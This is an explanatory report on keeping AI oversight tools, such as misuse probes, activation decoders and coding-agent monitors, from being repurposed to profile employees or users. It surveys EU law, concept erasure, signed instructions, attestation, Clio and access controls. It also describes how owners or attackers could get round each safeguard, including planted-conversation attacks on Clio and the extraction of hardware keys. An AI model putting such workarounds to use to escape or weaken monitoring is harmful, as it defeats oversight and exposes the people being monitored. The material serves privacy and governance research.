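Like the depression detector, a safety classifier could pass to a new owner and be used for a different decision without being altered. Suppose a company trains a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using prompts that a language model wrote. The probe's weights contain nothing about any real person. The company sells the probe to an employer that runs the same underlying model, and the employer uses the scores to decide whom to promote.

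A legal limit on the cyberattack probe would not cover a new probe trained to predict resignations, because the new probe has its own weights. The GDPR would restrict the company from training it on stored safety transcripts, which were collected for a different purpose. That restriction would not apply to invented conversations, because they have no earlier purpose to violate.

### Purpose limitation for models

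Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose two rules. The first would allow people to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data were collected. The second would require anyone who trains a model on an existing dataset to prove what the data were collected for and keep to those purposes, even if the data are anonymous.

| Stage | Duty |
|---|---|
| Before training | State the model's purpose, trace the original purpose of the data, and assess possible later uses, including unintended ones |
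| If the assessment finds a high-risk use | Register the model in a public database |
| Before publishing the weights of a registered model | Wait for the authority's decision, and publish the risk assessment with the model |
| When reusing, changing or republishing a model | Keep to its stated purpose |

The authority could also refuse publication and require hosted access, which lets people query a model without downloading it. The model's creator could then turn away anyone with an incompatible purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would give enforcement to the AI Office, a body within the European Commission, and build the register on the AI Act's existing database of high-risk systems.

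These rules would not stop a company from building a resignation probe out of invented conversations, because it could declare that purpose at the start. But evaluating workers is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the company would have to register the probe where employees and unions could find it. This would help limit function creep, because the company would have to acknowledge the new purpose publicly.

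The proposal is less clear about how closely two purposes must match. The first rule allows only the original purposes, while the project page's version of the second requires only compatible ones. A strict reading would block some harmless reuse. Kintsugi found that its work on depression could also help detect faked voices, because synthetic speech lacked the signals its model had learned to recognise. Few of the people who gave recordings would object to that. The looser reading would allow it, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR's compatibility test because companies apply it to themselves, using criteria that are "somewhat insubstantial and arbitrary". A regulator could decide on compatibility instead, though this would cause some delay.

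Large language models pose a bigger problem because they learn from text that millions of people posted for their own reasons, and few of them meant it for training a chatbot. Taken literally, the first rule would forbid almost every use of such a model. Ruschemeier told heise online that big technology companies should train only on data whose origin they can prove, but she was "not particularly hopeful". Since probes and monitors depend on these models, a workable rule would have to cover the oversight tool and leave the underlying model to other laws.

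### Can a tool that answers any question have a purpose?

Unlike the cyberattack probe, an activation decoder has no obvious purpose, because the same weights can help determine whether an agent is hiding something and whether its user plans to resign. A developer could register the decoder's purpose as "interpreting language models" and profile users without departing from it.

The AI Act already has this difficulty with chatbots. It classifies many systems by intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. MLex's *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* imagines that OpenAI bans all but a few valuable clients from using ChatGPT to screen CVs. It asks whether all of ChatGPT would then be high-risk, or only the service those clients use. One possible answer is to treat that service as a separate system because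 its purpose differs.

That answer would work well for oversight tools. A monitor has a definite purpose once a company installs it, gives it a standing instruction, chooses which sessions it reads and decides who receives its alerts. The company could register it as "detects coding agents that exceed their instructions and alerts the security team". Adding a question about resignations would then breach the registration, even though the model's weights had not changed. The company would have to update the entry if it changed what the questions were about or who received the alerts, but not each time it reworded a question.

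Research is harder to fit into such a register because people studying a model may ask a decoder hundreds of unplanned questions in a week. It would be reasonable to register a broad research purpose for them, with a ban on using the answers to make decisions about individuals.

### What existing law already covers

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier accept that the GDPR applies once someone uses a model to estimate a particular person's health. This makes the gap smaller for oversight tools than for the hospital's model, because a monitor running on live conversations processes personal data all the time.

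They still want an earlier limit, partly because an applicant who refuses the analysis may lose the job or the insurance policy. That is mainly an enforcement problem, since consent given under such pressure is invalid under the GDPR. Their stronger argument is that an insurer could build the depression model into a larger risk calculation that never stores or displays the diagnosis. The GDPR would still apply, but the applicant would have little chance of finding out.

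The AI Act has also changed since Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's January 2024 preprint, written before the final text was public. The ban on inferring emotions at work is now in force and covers inferences from a voice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to hiring. The guidelines interpret the medical exception narrowly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), a system for detecting burnout or depression at work would remain illegal under the draft guidelines.

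The depression detector is therefore probably illegal in European job interviews, no matter who trained it or what data it used. Some doubt remains because the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* are not binding, and they also state that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition. The insurer's version falls outside the ban because a customer's phone call does not take place at the customer's workplace.

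The ban applies whether or not a model is anonymous, because it prohibits a use in a particular setting. It may also cover guesses about intentions, as in Future of Privacy Forum's example of software that detects from an employee's face on video calls that they intend to resign. The guidelines suggest that it does, though the Act's wording leaves this unclear. But the ban does little about the monitors that developers run, which mostly read text.

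In their June 2025 talk *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, given after the AI Act had become law, Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2025) still described the reuse of trained models as outside both laws. That is fair for the sale of an anonymous model, but too broad for the buyer's later use of it.

### Can a model itself be personal data?

If a model's weights counted as personal data, the GDPR would also apply between training and use, closing the gap without a new law. Veale, Binns and Edwards (2018) argue in *Algorithms that remember* that some models should count. They base this on two kinds of attack. Model inversion recovers details about people in the training data, and membership inference reveals whether a particular person was among them. In one inversion attack, researchers combined a model that recommends doses of a blood-thinning drug with demographic facts about patients to work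 out the patients' genetic markers.

Veale and colleagues compare a model open to inversion with pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each name and somebody keeps the key. Pseudonymised data remain personal under the GDPR. With the model, the attacker's other information about the same people serves as the key. Veale and colleagues were cautious about how well inversion attacks would work in practice and knew of none outside research.

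Regulators have since taken different positions. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, preferred to judge models case by case. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the likelihood of anyone extracting those data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant.

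A linear probe would often pass that test, because a few thousand weights fitted to thousands of examples hold little information about any one person. A large decoder trained on real conversations might fail it, since it could memorise some of them. Even then, the resulting rights, such as access and erasure, would belong to the people in the training data, who may not include an employee the company later profiles with the decoder. Treating models as personal data therefore helps most when a company has trained a tool on its own staff's data.

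### Terms of use

Developers also try to use contracts to control their models. A safety team that published a probe could forbid employers from using it on their staff. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that courts would enforce many such terms. An open licence normally depends on copyright, because it permits copying that the law would otherwise forbid. But copyright does not protect purely functional things, and a model's weights may well be functional.

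Without copyright, the developer has at most an ordinary contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer reposted the probe and an employer downloaded that copy, the employer might never have agreed to the contract. Some US courts also refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying that copyright law allows.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach of such terms, despite obvious test cases. The licence for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, prohibits using it to harass people, but no developer had sued when people used the model to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney, however, had sued website operators for misusing open models. Developers had only suspended accounts, which works when they host the model but not after somebody has downloaded it.

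Henderson and Lemley think there are good reasons for many of these terms to be unenforceable, because they can discourage honest research and restrict competition. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with contract terms. Developers must require licensees to preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. The Act itself then requires the licensee to stop using the system, so that duty does not depend on the contract alone.

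### A developer using its own tool

A developer that turns its own monitor on people needs no licence, because it already has the weights. Terms of use cannot restrain it, because only the developer would be entitled to enforce them, and neither can hosted access, because the developer controls the host. A promise to customers or an agreement with a works council can bind it, because someone else can then complain if the developer breaks it.

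Legislation can go further. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's first rule covers using a model as well as transferring it, so it would apply to a tool that never left the company. The AI Act's ban on emotion recognition applies to employers as well as vendors. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban covers all stages of employment, from recruitment to dismissal. In the United States, where developers face no general purpose-limitation rule, a statute could prohibit using a safety monitor's outputs to set pay, price insurance or choose advertisements. Courts could apply it without deciding whether the weights were personal data or whether anyone owned them.

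That prohibition would be narrower than purpose limitation for models, but easier to apply to a monitor that answers any question, because it concerns what the developer does with the answer. It should still allow employers to discipline someone who deliberately used an agent to steal data, since detecting misuse is one of the monitor's original purposes. A register would help enforce the prohibition by giving inspectors a stated purpose to compare with the monitor's instructions and list of recipients. Inspectors would need access to both, because a developer can change them without publishing or selling anything.

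## Can engineering restrict a monitor to one purpose?

Engineering can keep outsiders and careless insiders from using a monitor for a second purpose, but it does much less to restrain the company that runs it. Even the company can't reuse data it has deleted, but deletion doesn't protect any other data. Most other measures, such as stripping personal attributes from activations or accepting only approved instructions, depend on settings the company can change.

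### Keeping only the verdict

A misuse probe needs a message's activations only while it computes a score. The system can then record whether the score passed the threshold and discard the activations, so a probe built later has no stored activations to read. Each yes/no flag carries at most one bit of information, but a year of dated flags under one person's name is a record of that person, so the flags also need a deletion date.

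A monitor may need the text only briefly. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents, for example, reviews sessions soon after they end and flags very few of them. A company with a similar monitor could delete every unflagged session after a day. The monitor would still review everything, but a manager who became curious about an employee could look back through one day of unflagged sessions instead of several months.

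Without stored sessions, the safety team could not test a new monitor on past sessions, find out what the old monitor missed, or connect an attacker's attempts spread over weeks. Reviewers could not check whether a flag was correct, and employees would lose records that might clear them. A sensible compromise is to keep unflagged sessions for a few days and flagged ones until someone settles the case.

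Courts can override a deletion schedule. In May 2025 a US judge hearing The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. Deletion also doesn't prevent a company from using the same monitor on people later.

### Removing an attribute from activations

A company that wants to keep activations, for example to retrain its misuse probes, could try to remove personal attributes from them first. Researchers call this concept erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the standard linear method, whose name is short for "least-squares concept erasure". It replaces each activation vector h with

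r(h) = h − W⁻¹ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average vector. W "whitens" the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. P picks out the part of the whitened vector that is correlated with the attribute, and W⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes that part while changing the vectors as little as possible on average.

Take a toy model whose activation vectors have two numbers, and four users, two of them minors.

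| User | Original vector | After halving the first number | After removing the difference | After doubling the first number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor 1 | (24, −2) | (12, −2) | (7, −7) | (14, −7) |
| Minor 2 | (−4, 12) | (−2, 12) | (−7, 7) | (−14, 7) |
| Adult 1 | (−8, −6) | (−4, −6) | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Adult 2 | (−12, −4) | (−6, −4) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) |

The average vector is (0, 0). The two numbers are uncorrelated, and the first varies twice as much as the second, so halving it gives them the same spread. (Full whitening would also set that spread to 1, but this factor cancels out.) The average minor is now at (5, 5) and the average adult at (−5, −5), so the groups differ along the diagonal. LEACE removes each user's position along that diagonal, which here means subtracting 5 from both of a minor's numbers and adding 5 to both of an adult's. Doubling the first number then restores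 the original scale, and both groups average (0, 0).

Equal averages defeat a linear probe. The probe's average score for a group, before σ is applied, equals its score for the group's average vector, so minors and adults now get the same average score. The usual training losses are convex, so variation in scores around a group's average cannot lower its loss unless that variation follows the labels. On average it no longer does, so no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. A probe trained on the four erased vectors would end up with weights of zero.

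The guarantee covers the loss but not the number of correct answers, and it holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser. In the example, the rule "a minor's first number is above 8" still classifies three of the four users correctly. The nonlinear rule "a minor's first number is above 8 or below −8" classifies all four correctly, and a small neural network could easily learn it.

Results on real data are similar. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the outputs of four image models for photographs of faces. On new photographs, linear probes for the erased attributes reached an AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55 (guessing gives 0.5), but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

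Concept erasure has other limits that better mathematics would not remove. Somebody has to name the attribute in advance, so a monitor with gender erased could still detect that a user plans to resign. Fitting the eraser requires examples labelled with the attribute, so a company that wants to erase information about its users' religion must first collect or guess the religion of some of them. Erasure also leaves the original text unchanged, so anyone who has it can ask an ordinary language model about the user.

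### What erasure costs

Newer methods also prevent small neural networks from recovering the erased attribute, but they degrade some of the other information in the activations. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tested erasure on 13 language models and three properties: gender, sycophancy and safety. After LEACE, a newly trained neural network was still, on average, more than 18 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, and it fell to that baseline in only 5 of 39 tests. Their method repeatedly trains a network to find the attribute, then shifts each vector to make the attribute harder to find, moving only in directions in which natural activations vary.

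Gender was the hardest property to remove because it is strongly correlated with profession, which the researchers wanted to preserve. The strongest version of their method reduced gender prediction to chance in 12 of the 13 models when they accepted a loss of up to five points in predicting profession, but in only 3 when they accepted a loss of up to one point. This version took about eight minutes on one GPU, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

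Two other studies used the same collection of short online biographies. *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) reduced gender prediction to about the level of guessing, but accuracy on profession fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. Two older methods left profession accuracy at 55.4% and 51.2%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) explains such losses: strong erasure often removes many dimensions, and useful information is lost with them.

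In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) trained one network to compress each activation vector and another to rebuild it from the compressed version plus the person's gender. Since the second network receives the gender separately, the compressed version doesn't need to contain it, and training penalises any trace of it. The table compares the results with those of Obliviator, the strongest earlier method, at similar accuracy in predicting gender. For BERT, guessing gender achieves roughly 56% accuracy.

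| Language model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, new method | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

These are large improvements, but the experiments involved predicting professions from biographies, not detecting misuse in chats. They also tested only whether particular networks could find the attribute, so a stronger one might still succeed. Simai and colleagues prove that their approach is secure under ideal conditions, but one of those conditions is that the attribute is independent of everything else worth keeping, and gender is not independent of profession.

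In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) measured how a chatbot's activations changed when a conversation hinted at the user's race, gender or age. They then removed that change while the model recommended films. This often reduced the influence of the hints more than telling the model to ignore demographics did, and it largely preserved performance on general benchmarks. How selectively it worked depended on the model and the attribute. The study measured what the models recommended, so it does not show whether a probe could still find the attribute.

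None of these experiments measured misuse detection, but a proof by He and colleagues shows where the cost would fall. Suppose that 30% of sessions by professional security testers contain a request that a cyber-misuse detector should flag, compared with 5% of other people's sessions. Suppose also that such a request raises the detector's raw score by 4 points. Testers then score higher on average by

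(0.30 − 0.05) × 4 = 1 point

LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. In the simplest case, it does this by giving a tester's session a score one point lower than another user's session of the same kind. The detector would then miss more of the testers' dangerous requests. Even after erasure, a lower score among sessions known to be dangerous would point to a tester. This conflict is unavoidable for linear scores, as He and colleagues prove. If the attribute and the task are correlated, no erasure can equalise the averages both overall and within each kind of session without destroying the linear signal that the task needs.

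Both effects appeared in chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the private attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. After LEACE, the AUC of a linear probe for collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. With a modified version that removes the attribute separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung, the attacker's AUC was about the same as with LEACE, but the lung probe's AUC was 0.865.

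After erasure, neural networks lost much less performance on the medical task than linear probes did, so a more elaborate misuse probe might also keep most of its performance. But a profiler could use the same kind of network. Against such attackers, He and colleagues recommend either non-linear erasure that accounts for the task or controls outside the data, such as access restrictions.

### Approved questions and signed instructions

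A company could also restrict the questions a monitor is used to answer, without changing the data it reads. Cryptographic signatures can enforce a list of approved questions. An approver reads the monitor's instruction and the list of people who will receive its alerts, then signs both with a private key. Before each run, the software computes a hash of the two, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, and checks it against the signature. If someone replaced a question about the agent's plans with one about whether the user planned to quit, the check would fail and the monitor would not start.

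For a probe, the approver would check the training labels and test results to see what the probe detects, then sign the weights, the layer and the threshold. For an activation decoder, the approver has to sign the questions as well as the weights.

Signing is good at stopping quiet edits, such as a line an engineer adds to help a colleague in the personnel department. But a signed instruction can still be too vague. A monitor instructed to "report anything unusual about this session" could describe a user's job search without any change to its instruction. Signing a template with a blank for the attribute, like the one Choi and colleagues used to identify a chatbot's assumptions about its user, would in effect approve every attribute. Limiting the monitor to fixed answers, such as "yes", "no" and a severity level, leaves less room for personal details but gives reviewers less help in understanding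 an alert.

The main drawback is delay, because safety teams often rewrite monitors quickly when a new kind of attack appears. Whoever controls the software can also delete the signature check.

### Hardware that proves which program ran

Attestation can reveal whether someone has removed the signature check from the monitor. A chip inside the server holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with that key. A remote computer can check the signed hash before it sends any data. Removing the signature check would change the hash, so it would no longer match the approved one.

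Apple has used this method at large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple lists every version of the server software in a public log designed so that nobody can secretly alter or delete an entry. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running a logged version can read it. Apple says that the servers keep no user data after answering and that its staff cannot log in to them. It also publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect.

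A monitor could work in a similar way to Private Cloud Compute, although that system is not an oversight tool. A customer's computer would release a session only to a server that had proved it was running the approved monitor with the approved instruction. The monitor would output only the approved kind of alert.

Attestation proves which program ran, not that the program is harmless. If Apple released a version of the program that also guessed users' ages, the chips would correctly report it and devices would accept it. Protection depends on outsiders reading the published software and objecting. They would easily spot a new line in an instruction, but would have much more trouble spotting a new ability hidden in a model's weights.

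The owner of the servers can also attack the hardware. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD servers. Someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 worth of equipment could in some cases extract the keys that sign the server's reports. Anyone with those keys could forge a report.

Attestation protects a customer who distrusts an AI provider better than it protects an employee who distrusts an employer. The customer's device can refuse to send a session to an unapproved server, but the employer owns the employee's laptop and can change which servers it accepts or copy the session before it is encrypted.

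Preventing everyone at the company from opening sessions would also weaken safety, because nobody could investigate an alert. The approved program could release flagged sessions to reviewers, but that would let people read some sessions again, and how much privacy remained would depend on the rule for flagging them.

### Clio and results about groups

Some questions about AI use don't require information about individuals. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to find out what people use Claude for without staff reading the conversations.

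A model first summarises each conversation, for example by stating its topic, and is instructed to leave out private details. The software turns the summaries into lists of numbers, groups similar ones, and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details. A final model reads the descriptions and removes groups that still contain private information. The software then arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

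Anthropic counts information as private if it could identify a person or a small group, such as a business with 15 employees. When it tested Clio on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, none of the final groups of conversations contained private information. Clio also assigned 94% of almost 20,000 invented conversations to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so this kind of privacy doesn't have to be expensive.

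Minimum group sizes would make it harder for a manager to monitor particular people. If Clio reported only on groups of at least 50 accounts, it would not report on three employees who were looking for other jobs. But an employer could still learn that many people at one site were discussing a union and act against the whole site. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that results about a community can harm its members without identifying anyone.

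Group results are also a poor way to find a single dangerous user, so Anthropic runs Clio differently for safety enforcement. This version drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic used it to find and ban a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Only a few staff have access, and Anthropic says it takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone.

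Anthropic described both uses in the same paper, so the safety version is not creep in Koops's sense. But the safety version shows that Clio's privacy depends on its configuration, because switching off some steps lets software that reports on groups find individual accounts.

Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had often wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and job applications. If a company's managers received such flags, a false alarm could reveal that an employee was looking for another job.

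The ordinary version can leak private information too. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (*CLIOPATRA*, 2026) ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations mixed with real public chats. An attacker who could write and add conversations, and who knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, recovered the target's illness in up to 65% of cases. When the attack produced an answer, it was nearly always right. The model that checks for private information missed major leaks. Signed instructions would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker's instructions were in the data.

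The attack is harder against a large collection of conversations, where fewer targets are vulnerable, and nobody tried it on Anthropic's live system. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude usage through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. It reported that outside testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the test did not cover an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, who knows a study's design and plants conversations in it. This objection seems fair because wider access gives more people the knowledge and a motive to do this.

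They would prefer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of randomness so that the published result barely depends on any one person. Tamkin and colleagues thought this would be hard to apply to detailed written descriptions. A company that needs only counts, such as how often agents fail in each programming language, could use it much more easily.

### Data and models that resist other uses

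Some researchers try to build the restriction into the data. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces "non-transferable examples", which are inputs altered so that one chosen model can process them normally and other models cannot. The method adds noise that does not change the output of the chosen model's first layer. Suppose this layer adds two input numbers. The input (3, 1) gives 4, and adding the noise (5, −5) turns the input into (8, −4), which still gives 4. A model whose first layer subtracts the second number from the first would get 12 instead of 2.

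The first layers of real models have many input directions that barely affect their output, and these directions differ from model to model. In one test, altering photographs lowered the authorised model's accuracy from 80.3% to 80.2% and that of four other models to 0.1% or less. The method worked less well with other choices of authorised model. One lost about nine percentage points, and unauthorised models still got up to 12.9% right on images altered for it. Altering an image took about a tenth of a millisecond, whereas fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting them, took more than half an hour per image in the same study.

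A company could add noise to its stored data so that only its misuse classifier could read them. The data would then be nearly useless to a thief, or to a product team that copied them to another model. But the method only restricts which model can read the data, so the owner could still use that model for other purposes. If the authorised model were a general language model, it could answer questions about users as readily as questions about misuse. Even with a narrow classifier, the owner could run the altered data through it and train a new probe on its activations, which the noise barely changes. The main tests also used images and models that process images, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would protect chat transcripts.

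*Self-Destructing Models* (2022) instead builds the restriction into the model, so that it resists adaptation to a harmful task but remains useful for its intended one. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates someone adapting the model to the harmful task, then changes the starting weights so that the attempt works badly. The developer also continues to train the model on its intended task. In a small experiment, this largely prevented a language model from learning to identify gender, while it could still classify professions.

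The task-blocking technique in *Self-Destructing Models* could be useful for safety tools that a developer publishes, such as an activation decoder that others might adapt to profile users. It is meant to make misuse require more computing power, data and skill, not to make it impossible. The developer has to foresee which tasks to block, and somebody with enough resources could train a different model. The paper presents the technique as a supplement to access controls, since no single strategy can prevent every harmful use.

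### What the owner can still do

An owner who holds the text and can change the system can get around every one of these measures, though some workarounds are more visible outside the company than others.

| Measure | How the owner could get round it | Would an outsider notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting sessions and activations | Start keeping new ones, since the old ones are gone | Only if the company announces it |
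| Concept erasure | Use the text, or copy the activations before erasure | No |
| Signed instructions | Sign a new question or remove the check | Only if an outsider holds the key or can inspect the software |
| Attested hardware | Release a new version, or send sessions to ordinary servers | Probably, if users' devices check the reports and somebody inspects new versions |
| Minimum group sizes | Lower the minimum | No |
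| Non-transferable examples | Train a new probe on the authorised model | No |
| Self-destructing models | Use an earlier copy of the weights | No |

The measures are still worth having, because much scope creep happens without an owner who is determined to repurpose the monitor. It can start when a product manager notices that a useful score already exists, or when an engineer does a colleague a favour. If the activations have been deleted and someone must sign off on each new question, repurposing the monitor takes a project, a budget and approval from somebody who may refuse. Deleting the activations also leaves less for a thief or a curious employee to take.

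An engineering measure can bind the owner only if it puts some part of the system out of the owner's reach. For example, a works council could hold the signing key and receive the hardware's reports directly. The employer would then need the council's approval to add a question about resignations to the monitor. But the employer could still build a second monitor outside the attested system, where the council's key would have no effect.

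## Which access controls and outside checks have kept surveillance tools to their purpose?

The contact-tracing system that Apple and Google released in 2020 kept to its purpose mainly because it had no central record to search. An AI company that has to investigate alerts can't fully copy that design, so it depends on access controls and audits. At the FBI, such controls sharply reduced improper searches of foreign-intelligence data, but only after years of violations, and for a time they didn't cover one search tool. A legislature can also remove a limit, as the EU did when it opened its database of asylum seekers' fingerprints to the police.

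### Data that carry their purpose

Purpose-based access control checks why someone is requesting data as well as who they are. Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues at IBM sketched an early design in *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), named after the oath that binds doctors to confidentiality. Each record carries a label listing the purposes its owner has agreed to, and each query declares a purpose. The database refuses the query if the person making it isn't authorized to use that purpose, or if the purpose doesn't cover every field requested. If the query passes, the database hides any record whose owner hasn't agreed to the declared purpose.

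In the paper's example, Alice lets an online bookshop use her data only to complete her purchase, while Bob also wants recommendations. A query tagged "recommendations" therefore returns Bob's orders but not Alice's. Mallory, a dishonest customer service employee, tags a query "purchase" and asks for credit card numbers. The database blocks this query because only the billing software may access them for that purpose. Mallory then asks for every customer's email address, which the database allows because customer service needs addresses to answer questions about orders. To catch such queries, the design includes a detector that compares each query with earlier ones. If customer service normally looks up unfinished orders and fewer than 1,000 records a day, a request for the whole customer list stands out.

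Byun, Bertino and Li (2005), in *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection*, arranged purposes in a tree, so that permission for a broad purpose covers the narrower ones below it. Data can also carry prohibited purposes. Let A contain the allowed purposes and everything below them, and let P contain the prohibited purposes and everything above or below them. The database grants a request with purpose q only if

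q ∈ A and q ∉ P

Suppose a company labels its stored agent sessions to allow searches for "company business" but prohibit searches for "personnel decisions", and the category "company business" includes both "personnel decisions" and "agent safety". A search for agent safety is allowed. A search to set someone's pay is blocked because it falls under personnel decisions. A search whose declared purpose is just "company business" is also blocked, because that category includes a prohibited purpose and people could otherwise get around the ban by giving a vague reason.

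These checks need little computing. Agrawal and colleagues point out that a system with fewer than 32 purposes can store each record's label as bits in a single computer word and check it in one operation. It is harder to ensure that users are honest, since they state their own purposes. Byun and colleagues check the stated purpose against the user's role, and can add conditions such as the user's current assignment, the time of day or the machine in use. But an investigator who has the right role and is only curious about a colleague would still get access by typing "agent safety".

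### One search, from request to audit

Suppose a company finds that a coding agent has pasted a password into a public code repository, and an investigator wants to search stored sessions for similar cases.

The investigator declares the purpose "agent safety", gives the incident number and describes what happened. The request covers only the agents' commands and their output, not the employees' messages, from sessions that used the repository from 3 to 9 November. The software checks the purpose, the investigator's role and the requested fields.

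Someone outside the investigator's team then reviews both the search and the reason for it. This approver might notice that the repository became public only on 6 November and cut three days from the search's date range. If passwords were still leaking, waiting for approval could do harm, so the company might let the investigator start at once and require approval within a day.

If 60 of 40,000 sessions match, the investigator sees the matching commands and a few lines around them, with a code in place of each employee's name. To learn a name, the investigator has to make another request with its own reason. Similarly, the US National Security Agency (NSA) usually replaces an American's name in its intelligence reports with a phrase such as "a U.S. person". The NSA revealed 24,487 of these masked identities to other agencies on request in 2025, up from 12,873 the year before, according to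 the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies. A single report about attempted cyberattacks on infrastructure caused the increase. Masking keeps names from readers who don't need them, but it gives little protection if the agency grants requests freely.

The software logs who searched, why, who approved it and which sessions the investigator opened. To make the log tamper-evident, it stores with each entry a hash that also covers the previous hash:

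Hᵢ = hash(entryᵢ, Hᵢ₋₁)

If somebody alters entry 12, H₁₂ changes, and so does every later hash. The company could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so it should send the latest hash each day to an outsider, such as a works council. The outsider can't learn anything about the sessions from the hash, but a rewritten log would no longer match it. A search that bypassed the logging software would leave no trace in the log or the hash.

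Some months later, an auditor picks a sample of searches and checks whether the stated incident existed, whether the search fitted it and where the results went. Agrawal and colleagues suggest two more ways to catch abuse. The first is to give people a log of each access to their own records, so that an employee could ask why someone had opened an old session. The second is to plant fake records. If spam arrives at a fake customer's address, somebody has stolen the customer list. A company could also plant a session in which an invented employee drafts a resignation letter, then see whether anyone in the personnel department asks about it.

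Controls like these assume that someone must run a separate search for each question. Schneier argues in *AI and Spying* that the need for human labour has always limited mass spying, and that AI removes this limit because it can sort and summarise millions of conversations. One edit to a standing monitor's instructions can replace thousands of searches, so each edit should need the same approval as a search, and the log should record how many people it affects.

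### TraceTogether and the Apple–Google design

Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running it exchanged temporary codes over Bluetooth and stored them for 25 days. Users who caught Covid-19 uploaded the stored codes to the health ministry, which could match them to phone numbers and call the people at risk. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the government's digital projects, promised that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

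On 4 January 2021, when about 78% of residents had joined, another minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The police had this power under Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code, which was older than the app, and had already used it once, in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not thought of the code when he made his promise.

The promise failed because a minister's assurance could not override a statute. The system's design didn't prevent this either, because the health ministry could link the codes to people. On 2 February 2021 Parliament passed a law that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and rape, and set penalties of up to two years in prison and a fine of S$20,000 for other uses. When the government closed the programme in February 2023, it said it had deleted the data, apart from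 the records in the murder case. The law seems to have been followed, although it permitted a use that the original promise had ruled out.

Apple and Google released their Covid-19 exposure notification system in May 2020 for health authorities to build apps on. Phones exchanged random codes that changed every 10 to 20 minutes. Users who tested positive could upload the keys that had generated their own codes, but not the codes their phones had picked up from other people. Every other phone downloaded the keys and checked for matches itself. The server held no record of who had met whom, so a police order to the health authority could not produce a list of contacts.

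Health officials couldn't get that list either, so they could not call the people at risk or trace how an outbreak had spread, and had to hope that users would act on a notification. This kind of design would weaken misuse monitoring more, because an attacker would disable a detector that ran on their own device.

### Section 702 and the FBI

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. This includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI can then search its share of the data for a particular American without a warrant. The Record's *New data shows increase in FBI searches of Americans’ data last year* gives the yearly counts.

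| Year to the end of November | FBI searches for Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

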